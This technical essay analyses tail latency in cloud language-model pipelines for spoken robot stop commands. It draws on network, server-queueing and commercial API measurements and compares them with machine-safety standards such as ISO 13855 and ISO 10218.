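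If the radio stops retrying a packet, the software that manages the connection has to detect the loss. Many cloud interfaces use TCP, the internet's standard method of reliable delivery. A TCP sender can detect a loss quickly if later packets arrive without the missing one, but after a very short request there may be no later packets, so the sender has to wait for a timer. For the first packet of a new connection, the standard sets this timer to one second and doubles it after each failure. Two losses in a row would delay a "stop" by three seconds before the server received anything. On a connection that streams sound, later packets do arrive, but the server's software can't read them until the missing one arrives.

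Even without losses, opening a secure connection usually takes two round trips before the robot can send its request. Keeping a connection open avoids this, but an idle connection can break without the robot detecting it until it next tries to send. Benchmarks tend to exclude connection setup time. In *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture*, for example, Anwar and Keshvadi (2026) excluded the first group of requests in every run because those requests included it.

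Weak signals and retransmissions also affect mobile networks. In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025), Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues streamed a vehicle's camera and laser-scanner data over 5G in Minneapolis. The round trip to a server in the same region averaged 36.6 milliseconds. When the signal went from good to poor, the delay of each sensor frame rose by about 48 per cent. Sensor frames are far larger than a spoken word, so this increase may not apply to a "stop". They also found that delays build up in a stream, so one late frame makes the next ones more likely to be late. A robot may send sound and camera images over the same link, in which case a "stop" behind late frames would also be late unless the robot's software sent speech first.

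### Moving from one cell to the next

A robot that crosses a building has to switch between access points or base stations. Yan and colleagues describe how this handover works in 5G. The device keeps reporting the strength of the signals it receives. Once a neighbouring cell has been stronger by a set margin for a set time, the network requests capacity from that cell. The device then disconnects from the old cell and can't send or receive until it connects to the new one, which can take several attempts if the signal is weak. Messages pile up during this gap and then arrive in a burst, which creates another short queue.

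In one test, someone walked between two cells with a phone receiving a steady stream of data. The queueing delay was normally below 20 milliseconds but rose above 200 milliseconds during handovers. In another recording, several packets were lost and the ping time jumped from under 50 milliseconds to more than 1.5 seconds, long enough for a robot moving at one metre per second to travel 1.5 metres.

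When a phone moved across the whole floor, the 99th-percentile round trip was 124 milliseconds, compared with 40 milliseconds for phones that stayed still. The higher figure is the relevant one for a mobile robot, because people usually need to stop a robot while it is moving. Developers who test the network with the robot standing still in the laboratory will miss handovers. A 99th percentile of 124 milliseconds is also compatible with spikes of 1.5 seconds, if they affect fewer than one message in a hundred.

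Handovers can also repeat. Fezeu and colleagues found that their vehicle sometimes switched to a new cell and back within 15 seconds, especially when turning corners. Handovers raised the delay of its sensor frames by up to 85 per cent.

### How slow do working networks get?

Delays can be much shorter on a private network. Seisa, Pagliari and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Deployment of a 5G-Connected Edge-Controlled Aerial Robot in Industrial Subterranean Mines*, flew a drone through a working mine in northern Sweden while a server at the site steered it over 5G. The mine's operators had reserved part of the network for low-delay uses and kept workers' phones on another part. Coverage from the base stations in the tunnels overlapped. The longest delays were 34 milliseconds from the drone to the server and 27 on the way back, so the network would have added at most 61 milliseconds to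 a round trip.

The robot's own modem can matter more than the network. In *Measurement-Driven O-RAN Diagnostics with Tail Latency and Scheduler Indicators*, Raptis, Bachan and Verdone (2026) placed two devices six metres from the same 5G base station and pinged through each every 0.2 seconds. One was an ordinary Samsung phone and the other was built around a separate modem, which is closer to what a robot would carry. Their median delays were similar, so a developer who compared only medians would see hardly any difference. But the phone's p95 was 14 milliseconds and the modem's was 250, with rare stalls of several seconds. With larger packets, the modem's p95 was 406 milliseconds. The researchers didn't find out why.

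| Network and device | Usual round trip (ms) | Slow cases (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yan and colleagues, 5G, phone at rest | Mostly 15 to 40 | 40 (p99) |
| Yan and colleagues, 5G, moving phone | Mostly 15 to 40 | 124 (p99), and a spike above 1,500 |
| Seisa and colleagues, private 5G, drone | 16 (average) | 61 (longest delays each way, added) |
| Raptis and colleagues, 5G, phone | Under 14 (median) | 14 (p95) |
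| Raptis and colleagues, 5G, separate modem | Similar to the phone | 250 (p95), and stalls of several seconds |

Network latency is similarly low in a deployed system for autonomous vehicles. *Real-World Deployment of Cloud-based Autonomous Mobility Systems for Outdoor and Indoor Environments* (2025) reports a median one-way time of 28 milliseconds and a 99th percentile of 42 milliseconds for sending a message to the cloud over 5G. A round trip would take longer.

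Robotics researchers often don't publish the slow cases. *Communication Architecture for Autonomous Power-to-X Platforms* (2025), which covers a project with legged inspection robots, reports transfer times for files of about 223 kilobytes, roughly the size of a compressed photograph. The median was 240 milliseconds over a public 5G network and about 70 milliseconds over an on-site network, but the excerpted comparison includes only medians.

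 It gives no picture of how long an unlucky transfer took.

*PEBRE* (2026), which describes a computer add-on for the Pepper robot, measured ping times over Wi-Fi at distances of up to 32 metres but discarded them because they varied a lot from moment to moment and didn't depend on distance. That was reasonable for a study of distance, but the variation would have been the most relevant result for a spoken stop.

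Longer tests help, but *Performance Evaluation of Parallel Wi-Fi Redundancy with Deferral Techniques* (2025) cautions that even with many packets, the longest delay measured on Wi-Fi is not a reliable estimate of the longest possible one. The paper's experiment sent each packet over two Wi-Fi channels, and no packet failed on both. Using two channels makes total loss less likely, but both can still fail if the robot drives out of range.

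### Dead spots and outages

A robot's route can take it through places with no usable signal. *Closed-Loop Sionna-Isaac Sim Co-Simulation Framework for Wireless-Aware Robot Navigation over ROS 2* (2026) simulates a robot that drives at three metres per second past buildings that block the radio signal. On the shortest route, the robot had no usable signal for 7.9 of 81.2 seconds, so a "stop" sent at a random moment would have about a one in ten chance of being sent during the gap. If the gap was continuous, a command sent during it would wait about four seconds on average, while the robot covered about 12 metres. The gap disappeared when the route planner gave enough weight to signal strength. The simulation had no moving obstacles, and real coverage is less predictable.

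A whole fleet can also lose its cloud service at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026), the police spoke only of a "system malfunction". According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article published in July, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, and their software followed a rule to stop where they were. One passenger sat on the elevated road for almost two hours, and the car's emergency button did not bring effective help.

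If that account is right, Baidu had programmed the cars to stop when they lost their connection to the cloud. A robot that needs the cloud only to interpret speech would keep moving unless a watchdog stopped it.

### Sharing a server

A request that reaches the data centre usually shares a chip with other customers' requests. Decoding a single answer leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused, so the server handles many requests as a batch and fetches the model's parameters once for all of them. This makes the service much cheaper, but each step takes somewhat longer, and memory limits how many requests the server can handle at once. Anwar and Keshvadi calculated that the results of prefill for one 4,096-token prompt take up about half a gigabyte with Llama-3.1-8B. On their 24-gigabyte NVIDIA L4, at most 15 such prompts fit beside the model, so a sixteenth has to wait. If the prompts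 share 90 per cent of their text, the server can store that part once, and up to 139 fit.

Anwar and Keshvadi's study, from November 2026, compares vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models on servers. The requests imitated teams of AI agents, with six requests per team: one from a planner, four from workers and one from an agent that combined the results. They varied the length of the prompts, how much text the prompts shared and how often requests arrived. In one test, every prompt had 4,096 tokens, 90 per cent of them shared, and the teams arrived in bursts at an average of 0.72 requests per second. That was less than half of what vLLM could sustain, and no lasting backlog formed.

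With vLLM's default settings, the median TTFT in this test was 0.52 seconds and the p95 was 12.5 seconds. Most of the gap arose because chunked prefill was off. Chunked prefill splits a long prompt into chunks so that the server can continue with other requests in between. The version in the test, 0.6.3, turned it on by default only if the developer allowed contexts of more than 32,768 tokens, and Anwar and Keshvadi had set the limit to 16,384. The server therefore processed each prompt in one go while other requests waited. With chunked prefill turned on, the median stayed at about half a second and the p95 fell to about 3 seconds.

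The 12.5-second delay probably came from a burst of requests that built up a queue, which later cleared. At full load, the server completed about 1.6 requests per second, so 12.5 seconds corresponds to about 20 requests, and one long prompt ahead in the queue can't explain it. Requests that arrived alone were just as exposed to long delays. The planner's request arrived alone, much like a spoken "stop", and its p95 was 31 times its median.

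Newer versions of vLLM use chunked prefill by default wherever possible, so a robot's developer is less likely to run into this delay today. The L4 is also a modest chip. But the study shows that a server can have a p95 of more than ten seconds even with a good median and spare capacity.

SGLang, which used chunked prefill from the start, had a p95 of 1.3 seconds with the same requests. Anwar and Keshvadi suspect that it kept an advantage because of the order in which it serves waiting requests, although they didn't test this separately. vLLM serves requests in order of arrival, while SGLang starts with the one that has the most tokens in the cache. SGLang's rule could delay a robot that sends "stop" with its own short prompt. A 100-token prompt can have at most 100 tokens in the cache, so it might have to wait behind every request with a long, mostly cached prompt.

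### Servers that fall behind

While requests arrive faster than the server can complete them, the queue keeps growing. At 1.68 requests per second, vLLM's median TTFT with default settings was 45.5 seconds and its p95 was 79 seconds. The p95 was only 1.7 times the median, compared with 24 times at the lighter load. A small ratio can therefore mean either that the server is consistently fast or that all requests are waiting in the queue.

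The server doesn't have to be much too slow. Let δ be the share of arriving requests that it fails to keep up with, and T the length of the rush. A request that arrives halfway through waits about

δ ÷ (1 − δ) × T ÷ 2

Anwar and Keshvadi measured a shortfall of 4.4 per cent in one configuration. At that shortfall, the formula gives a wait of about 14 seconds halfway through a ten-minute rush and 28 seconds halfway through a twenty-minute rush. It overestimated the delays in their tests by a factor of 1.6 on average, because agents that are waiting for an answer don't send their next request. It still explains why a short benchmark can miss the problem.

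A lost cache can overload a server without any extra customers. If none of the prompt is in the cache, prefill takes about ten times as much work as when 90 per cent of it is. In a preliminary run with no shared text, vLLM became overloaded at 0.72 requests per second, a rate that took under half of its capacity when prompts shared text. A restart empties the cache, and the server can't answer until the restart finishes, which took 136 seconds for vLLM and 157 for SGLang. Some of the chips were rented at a discount that allowed the cloud provider to take them back. This happened twice, and a replacement was ready within 20 minutes each time.

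In *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (October 2026), Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues ran three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip. They varied the prompt length from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens and the number of simulated users from 5 to 1,000. Each user sent a new request as soon as the last one was complete. For the longest prompts, they report median times to first token (TTFTs) of roughly 90 to 750 milliseconds and 99th percentiles of 6 to 9 seconds. This gap could reflect rare, long stalls. They suggest differences in memory and cache state as a possible cause, but they didn't record either, so the cause remains open.

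However, the p99s are averages over all eight user counts, two of which overloaded the server. The following figures are averages over all prompt lengths.

| Simulated users | Median TTFT (seconds) | p99 TTFT, depending on the model (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| 500 | 12 | 23 to 28 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 39 to 48 |

With fewer than 200 users, the p99 was also below 0.4 seconds. The two overloaded levels are enough to produce an average of 6 to 9 seconds, even if the server answered promptly at the other six load levels. The medians of 90 to 750 milliseconds probably weren't averaged in the same way, because the median at 500 users was about 12 seconds. So the contrast may come largely from mixing results taken when the server was overloaded with results taken when it wasn't. The benchmark is much better evidence that delays rise suddenly somewhere between 200 and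 500 users. A robot developer who rents a cloud model can't see how close the provider's server is to that point.

### Commercial services

Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, timed commercial interfaces from the customer's side. Every hour for five days in July 2025, they asked models from several companies to tell the same story in up to 512 tokens. Llama-3.1-405B, hosted by Together AI, took between 6.5 and 449.9 seconds to give its complete answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro were much steadier, with standard deviations of 37 per cent and under 4 per cent of their average times, compared with 135 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. These models are now old, and 120 calls per model are too few to estimate how often delays of several minutes occur.

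These times are for whole answers, and a stop call needs far fewer than 512 tokens. If the slowest answer took 450 seconds because each token took 0.9 seconds, an early halt token would still have arrived quickly. But if the request spent most of that time in a queue, even the first token would have taken minutes. It's impossible to tell from the published times which happened. Llama-3.1-70B's times also varied widely when the researchers called it from two other American states, so a bad local connection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

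Customers can pay for steadier service. With OpenAI's priority option, GPT-4o's average time fell from 9.4 to 5.1 seconds, and the standard deviation fell from 26 to 16 per cent of the average. In the same study, times also varied less on servers that Together AI rents out for a single customer's use.

The same open model can respond slowly more often at one provider than at another. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, analysed requests from the last quarter of 2025 that had passed through AI Ping, a service that measures model providers and routes requests to them. The share of slow responses ranged from under 0.3 per cent at some providers to nearly 5 per cent at others. At the higher rate, about one "stop" in 20 would be slow. The paper doesn't give the threshold for a slow response, so these shares can't be converted into metres travelled.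 Several of the researchers work for the team behind AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that the choice of provider matters.

Some providers also reported failures misleadingly, by returning a success code with an empty answer. A robot's software could easily treat an empty answer to "stop" as "nothing to do". A clear error message would have let it try again at once.

Retries also add delay. A provider that limits requests refuses the excess ones quickly, but client software usually pauses before trying again and often doubles the pause each time. With pauses of one, two and four seconds, three refusals delay a request by seven seconds. In Bajrami and colleagues' robot benchmark, the software could wait up to a minute. Pausing protects an overloaded server and suits most programs, but a stop request should have its own allowance so that the robot's routine requests can't use it up.

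If no reply comes, the software needs a timeout, after which it sends the request again. Suppose an answer normally takes half a second. With a ten-second timeout, if the second attempt succeeds, the halt comes after 10.5 seconds. A one-second timeout would cut that to 1.5 seconds, but it would also abandon some requests that were about to succeed and send extra requests when the server was busiest.

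### Several calls in a row

A spoken "stop" may need more than one call. It might go to a speech recogniser, then to a model that handles the conversation, and then to a second model that calls the stop function. If each call has a probability p of being slow, independently of the others, the probability that a command meets at least one slow call out of n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a command needs three calls and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of being slow, the chance that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. A model that checks three sensors before it calls the stop function makes four requests, which raises the chance to 19 per cent. With ten calls, it is 40 per cent.

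Adding the p95s of the parts can give a figure far below or far above the p95 of the whole chain, for example when each of three calls normally takes 0.3 seconds and occasionally takes 3 seconds.

| Chance that a call is slow | Sum of the three p95s (seconds) | Actual p95 if slow calls are independent (seconds) | Actual p95 if all three are slow together (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
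| 6% | 9.0 | 3.6 | 9.0 |

When 4 per cent of calls are slow, each call's p95 is still 0.3 seconds, so the three p95s add up to 0.9 seconds. But if the calls are independent, more than 11 per cent of commands include at least one slow call, and the actual p95 for a command is 3.6 seconds. When 6 per cent of calls are slow, each call's p95 rises to 3 seconds and the sum to 9 seconds, although two independent calls are rarely slow on the same command.

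If the three calls are always slow together, adding their p95s gives the correct p95 for the whole command. But if they are slow 4 per cent of the time, the p95 leaves out the one command in 25 that takes 9 seconds. If the calls were slow independently, all three would be slow in only about one command in 15,600.

Real delays probably lie between these extremes, because slow calls often have a common cause. A weak radio signal delays every message the robot sends while the signal stays weak. Two models from the same provider may share servers, and they share the provider's busy hours. Li and colleagues found that requests peaked around 3 to 4 p.m. Beijing time.

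The event that makes someone say "stop" can also slow the answer. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis came to thousands of dark traffic lights. They could treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes sent the company's staff a request for confirmation first. According to the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Waymo said that a "concentrated spike" in these requests had delayed the replies. People answered those requests, but a shared language-model server could fall behind in the same way. If a shelf collapses in a warehouse with 50 robots, many people may shout "stop" within a few seconds, and all the robots may send new camera images at once.

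Developers can avoid the arithmetic by timing the whole chain for each command, from the end of the spoken word to the halt order. They would have to do this with moving robots, at busy times and on the network the robots will use, because a test at a quiet time leaves out most of the causes of coinciding delays.

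## Why does the worst case matter more than the average?

Busy servers, weak signals and retries make a small share of answers, called the tail, far slower than the rest. The claim that the tail matters more than the average rests on four premises. Until the halt order arrives, the robot travels a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the delay. Harm begins at a threshold, such as contact with a person. Each stop is a separate chance of harm. A fast answer last time doesn't make up for a slow one now. If all four are true, the danger depends on how many answers arrive too late, and that number can differ widely between two systems with the same average delay.

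Take two invented systems. System A always issues the halt order after 0.6 seconds. System B takes 0.3 seconds in 97 per cent of cases and 6 seconds in the other 3 per cent, which gives it a mean of 0.47 seconds. The robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, and a person is standing half a metre ahead. Ignoring braking,

deadline = clearance ÷ speed = 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 second

B has the better mean but misses this deadline on 3 per cent of stops, while A never misses it. Over 100 stops, the chance that B misses the deadline at least once is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

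A developer who checked only the 95th percentile (p95) would miss B's slow answers. Since 97 per cent of B's answers take 0.3 seconds, its p95 is also 0.3 seconds, half of A's. The slow answers show up only in higher percentiles such as the p99, which is 6 seconds.

A isn't safer at every distance, though:

| Clearance (metres) | Deadline (seconds) | Stops missed by A | Stops missed by B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
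| 0.1 | 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 100% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 3% |
| 4 | 8 | 0% | 0% |

With only 20 centimetres to spare, B is much better than A, because A's typical answer already comes too late. The choice between them depends on the slowest answers only when typical answers arrive in time and the slowest don't.

### Testing the premises

Speed multiplied by delay gives the exact distance travelled only when the speed is constant. A robot that is speeding up travels further. An arm that runs out of stored movements pauses, as the UR10e arm did after at most 1.25 seconds, and more delay adds no distance until the next chunk of movements arrives.

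The threshold does most of the work in the argument. Suppose a robot is scraping along a painted wall, and every extra centimetre costs the same to repaint. Then

expected harm = harm per metre × speed × mean delay

and the tail counts only through its effect on the mean. B would do about a fifth less damage than A. A collision with a person works differently. A robot that stops one centimetre short of someone does no harm, and stopping 40 centimetres short is no better. If every collision is equally bad,

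expected harm = harm per collision × share of answers after the deadline

Real thresholds are not perfectly sharp. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs about 6 centimetres to stop, so if the halt order comes slightly too late, the robot hits at less than full speed. Contact isn't always the threshold either. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) explains that one way of sharing a workspace lets the robot touch people as long as the force of impact stays within limits, which makes the threshold a level of force.

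The tail can also matter without any threshold if harm grows faster than distance. If harm grew with the square of the distance, B would cause more than three times as much harm as A on average.

A threshold doesn't always make the worst case matter more than the average, however. In the example, the person always stands half a metre away. If the clearance were equally likely to be anything from zero to three metres, A would miss 10 per cent of stops and B about 8 per cent. Each figure is the system's mean distance divided by three metres, so the mean alone would again determine which system misses fewer stops. But if the robot never comes within half a metre of anyone, A misses nothing and B still misses 3 per cent. The tail therefore matters most for robots that keep a minimum distance, as safety standards require of many machines.

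The 95 per cent chance of a miss assumes that slow answers are independent of each other. If they came in runs of ten, as they might during a network fault, the chance of at least one miss in 100 stops would fall to about 26 per cent. But each bad run would contain ten misses, so the expected number would still be three.

Within a single stop, only the total delay matters, so a fast stage can make up for a slow one, but time saved on one stop can't make up for a delay on another. Over 100 stops, B saves 29 seconds on the 97 fast ones and loses 16 on the three slow ones. Its total delay is 13 seconds shorter than A's, but that doesn't protect anyone in the robot's path during the three slow stops.

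### The same reversal in measured data

The three cloud models in the robot benchmark by Bajrami and colleagues show a similar reversal. With the full conversation history, GPT-4o-mini had the shortest median, at 4.4 seconds, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 4.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 5.9. At p95, Gemini was the fastest at 8.5 seconds, followed by Claude at 9.9 and GPT-4o-mini at 13.0.

The best model depends on the deadline. GPT-4o-mini and Claude would meet a five-second deadline in more than half of cases, and Gemini in less than half. With a nine-second deadline, Gemini would be late in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, and each of the other two in more than 5 per cent.

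These times are for whole turns, not for a halt, and the ranking is fairly uncertain. Each p95 depends on the slowest 25 or so of 500 turns, and two random rankings of three models would be exact opposites one time in six. Claude is the only cloud model with a p95 for trimmed history, so nobody can check whether the reversal persists there. Still, the data show that a developer can't infer the slow cases from the median.

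*RoboClock* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about the threshold through a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, each with a time limit. In one task, the robot has to freeze within two, four or eight seconds of a light turning red, depending on the difficulty, and it fails if it freezes too late. Zhao and colleagues ran each model twice, once with the simulated world paused while the model computed and once with the world still moving.

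| Model | Reacted in time, world paused | Reacted in time, world moving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30.0% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.6% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23.8% | 2.5% |
| π0.5, trained on most of the tasks | 17.5% | 16.7% |

The figures cover 24 tasks that require a reaction to a sudden event, at the easiest difficulty. GPT-6 Astra was the best of the four when computing time didn't count and nearly the worst when it did. Gemini kept more of its successes, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its needing fewer turns. π0.5 kept almost all of its successes because it computes its movements quickly.

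In a further test, GPT-6 Astra produced tokens at different speeds. Its success on these tasks rose from 6.2 per cent at 35 tokens per second to 26.3 per cent at 3,000, but the gains diminished above about 1,000. A threshold should produce this pattern, because extra speed helps little once the answer is on time. The tasks used visual cues instead of speech, and most required the arm to do something more difficult than stop. The published scores also don't separate consistent delays from occasional ones, so they support the threshold premise more than the claim about rare long delays.

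### Response time in machine-safety standards

Machine builders have long had to decide which response time to plan for. A light curtain is a row of light beams that stops a machine when someone reaches or walks through it. If it is too close to the machine, the person arrives before the machine has stopped. ISO 13855, an international standard, gives the minimum distance. The 2010 edition, reproduced without changes in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2019), uses the formula

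S = K × T + C

S is the distance from the curtain to the danger. K is how fast the person approaches, 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for a reaching hand. T is the time from when the person breaks the beam until the machine is no longer dangerous. C allows for how far a hand can get past the beams before they detect it. In one of the standard's examples, the curtain takes 30 milliseconds to respond and the machine takes 250 to stop. With a C of 128 millimetres, the distance is 1,600 × 0.28 + 128 = 576 millimetres.

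T has to be a maximum. The 2010 edition defines it as the sum of two maximum times, one for the safeguard and one for the machine. A guidance annex recommends measuring at least ten times, in the conditions that produce the longest stop. The designer then uses the greater of the highest value and the mean plus three standard deviations. Except for machines that monitor their own stopping time, the annex advises against using the mean alone, because about half of all stops would take longer. It also advises against discarding outliers unless they are measurement errors.

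The current edition is stricter in some respects. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) defines the response time of a protective device as a maximum. It defines T as an interval that typically includes an allowance for uncertainty. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by a maker of safety equipment, designers who measure T use the highest of ten values. The formula is now

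S = K × T + DDS + Z

where DDS replaces C and Z covers other allowances, such as measurement error or worn brakes. For machines that move towards people, designers add a further term. It begins with the machine's speed multiplied by T, the same product as in the argument about the tail, and also allows for the machine speeding up before it brakes.

Ten measurements make sense for a brake, whose stopping times vary little, but they can easily miss a language model's rare slow answers. The chance that ten tests of System B include no slow answer is 0.97¹⁰, or 74 per cent. All ten would then take 0.3 seconds, the standard deviation would be zero, and the designer would allow 48 centimetres for a person walking towards the robot. During a six-second answer, that person covers 9.6 metres. More tests wouldn't solve the problem, because the rule of three standard deviations covers 99.7 per cent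 of cases only if the times follow a bell curve. In the long run, the rule gives 3.4 seconds for B, and 3 per cent of B's answers take longer.

Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO 10218. If a robot shares its space with people and avoids contact by slowing down or stopping, it has to keep a separation distance that depends on its speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the formula from ISO/TS 15066, an earlier technical specification:

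separation = human speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot speed × reaction time + braking distance + allowances

ISO has since moved most of that specification into *Robotics* (2025), the second part of ISO 10218, which covers the separation distance in a binding annex.

The reaction time multiplies both speeds, because the person and the robot may be moving towards each other. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example with a person walking at 1.6 metres per second and a robot moving at 1 metre per second. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the required separation is 1.90 metres. An extra 60 milliseconds adds 15.6 centimetres, so every extra second adds 2.6 metres. The paper uses an upper limit for the reaction time. Applying the same numbers to the two invented systems shows how much that choice matters:

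| Reaction time used | Separation for A (metres) | Separation for B (metres) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Longest | 2.9 | 17.0 |

By the mean, B could work closer to people than A. By the longest time, it would need a small hall to itself.

Engineers who set out to calculate a maximum can end up with something closer to the slowest ordinary case. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adds up worst-case stopping times for a Unitree G1 humanoid in a small work cell at Siemens, with a light curtain and a radio link. No language model was involved in the stop. The paper gives a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, of which up to one second is the robot coming to a balanced halt. The individual figures add up to this total if the radio message takes 39 milliseconds, the top of the listed latency range. But the system also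 has a limit of 192 milliseconds, after which the robot stops by itself. Using that limit raises the sum to 1.27 seconds and the distance a walking person can cover from about 1.8 metres to 2.0. When the researchers deliberately cut the connection, the robot took between 0.5 and 1.3 seconds to stand still, so the larger sum is the better estimate of the worst case.

None of these standards was written for a spoken stop. ISO 13855 covers devices such as light curtains, pressure-sensitive mats and two-hand controls. Ding, Cui and colleagues note that even an emergency-stop button counts only as a supplement to the main protection. The first part of ISO 10218 excludes household products and service robots that deal with the public (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*), so it does not cover a robot that carries trays around a kitchen.

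The standards still support the argument by analogy, because they address the same problem, a person who may reach a moving machine before it stops, and they use the longest time. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 also excludes machines whose stopping performance "cannot be predicted". A cloud model with occasional delays of unknown length would probably fall into that group.

### Do slow answers cluster in emergencies?

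A miss rate of 3 per cent is an average over all stops, most of which are routine. Suppose one stop in ten is urgent. If 20 per cent of the answers to urgent stops are slow, and only 1.1 per cent of the others, the overall rate is still 3 per cent. A test made up mostly of routine stops would then understate the miss rate for urgent ones almost sevenfold. There is reason to expect slow answers to cluster somewhat in urgent stops, but little of this clustering has been measured.

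| Circumstance | Why the answer may be slow | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot is moving | It switches between radio cells | Measured: 99th-percentile round trip of 124 milliseconds for a moving phone, 40 for phones at rest |
| The conversation is long | Longer prompts take more work and use up the customer's allowance | Measured in one run without caching: 17.6 seconds early on, 85 seconds late |
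| Several hazards occur together | The model keeps calling functions and doesn't finish its turn | Observed by Bajrami and colleagues, but not compared with calmer moments |
| Several people speak | Each voice can restart the silence timer | Reasoned from how the timer works |
| Many robots need help at once | Requests queue at the server | Reasoned; the nearest real case is Waymo's power cut, when people answered the requests |

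The increase for the moving phone is small, 84 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. The long conversation had a far larger effect, but that may have little to do with emergencies, because an accident can also happen at the start of a session. The benchmark's hazards came only after a calm opening phase, so the run can't separate the effect of conversation length from that of the hazards, although length is the more likely cause of the slowdown.

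The most suggestive case is the run in which Gemini kept calling the stop function while facing several hazards at once. The camera was off, a person was nearby and the operator was pressing Gemini to break the rules. Bajrami and colleagues then limited every turn to 20 function calls. Gemini still reached the limit on 21 turns, nearly all of them in two of its five sessions with trimmed history. The first halt may well have been prompt, but a robot in this state wouldn't respond if the person next said "back up, my hand is caught".

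A spoken stop could be processed faster in an emergency. People in danger tend to shout one short word, which takes less time to say and transcribe than a polite request. They may also use the plainest word, which leaves the model less to interpret. Nobody seems to have compared response times for alarmed and calm speakers. Until someone does, it seems wise to assume that urgent stops are slow at least as often as routine ones.

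### Slower motion and everyday use

Moving more slowly is a simple and reliable way for a robot to make up for a slow language model, because halving the speed doubles the deadline. The slowest answer determines how far the speed must fall. With half a metre of clearance, System A is safe at up to 0.83 metres per second, while System B is safe in every case only below 0.083. To cross a four-metre kitchen, the robot would need about 5 seconds with A and 48 with B. If the developer sets the speed for the worst case, the slowest answers therefore also slow the robot's everyday work.

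Slowing the robot doesn't slow the person, either. The usual speed rule for industrial robots, as Parma and colleagues give it, assumes that someone is walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. They used a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 25 centimetres. With the person three metres away, the rule allows the robot to move at about 2.1 metres per second. If the reaction time is A's 0.6 seconds, it allows 1.2 metres per second. With B's 6 seconds, the robot would have to stand still whenever anyone was within 9.85 metres.

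A robot can lose much of its output when its designers plan for the worst case. In a simulation of just over four hours, an arm that followed the usual rule averaged 15 per cent of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of its task. A controller that could swerve around the person completed 994, although it often left its path. Both assumed the same reaction time, so the gap came from how they responded to the person and not from slow computing.

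Mean delay matters for most of what people ask a robot to do. A six-second delay before the robot starts fetching a cup only annoys the user, and over a day of such requests the mean determines how long people wait. The effect on trust is harder to judge. People may well prefer a robot that usually responds in 0.3 seconds to one that always takes 0.6, but someone used to 0.3 seconds may also stand closer and speak up later, leaving less clearance when a response is slow. This is speculation, since none of the timing studies measured trust. If a separate model handles stops, the developer doesn't have to trade mean delay against worst-case delay and can choose that model by its slowest responses alone.

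### How many late stops are acceptable?

The literal worst case can't be used to compare cloud systems, because any of them can lose its connection, which makes the worst-case delay infinite for all of them. Whether any design can guarantee an upper limit is a separate question. In practice, a developer has to choose a deadline and decide what share of stop commands may miss it.

An acceptable miss rate can be worked out from the number of stops. If misses are independent and rare, the chance of at least one in n stops is about n times the miss rate. Keeping that chance below 1 per cent over 100 stops requires a miss rate below about 1 in 10,000. B's rate is 300 times as high as that. A fleet needs a stricter limit than a single robot, because 100 robots with ten spoken stops a day each would still produce a late stop every ten days on average at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

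The acceptable rate of late stops also depends on what else protects people. If a separate sensor stops the robot in 99 of 100 cases where the spoken stop comes too late, the developer can accept 100 times as many late stops for the same number of collisions. This holds only if the sensor and the spoken stop don't tend to fail together.

Industrial safety engineers work with far lower failure rates. Ding, Cui and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design for an emergency-stop button with 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 136 million hours. If a robot with System B received one stop command an hour, it would answer late about once every 33 hours on average. The comparison is rough because the Siemens figure covers equipment faults, not slow answers, but the two rates differ by a factor of about four million, which is too large for any plausible correction to close.

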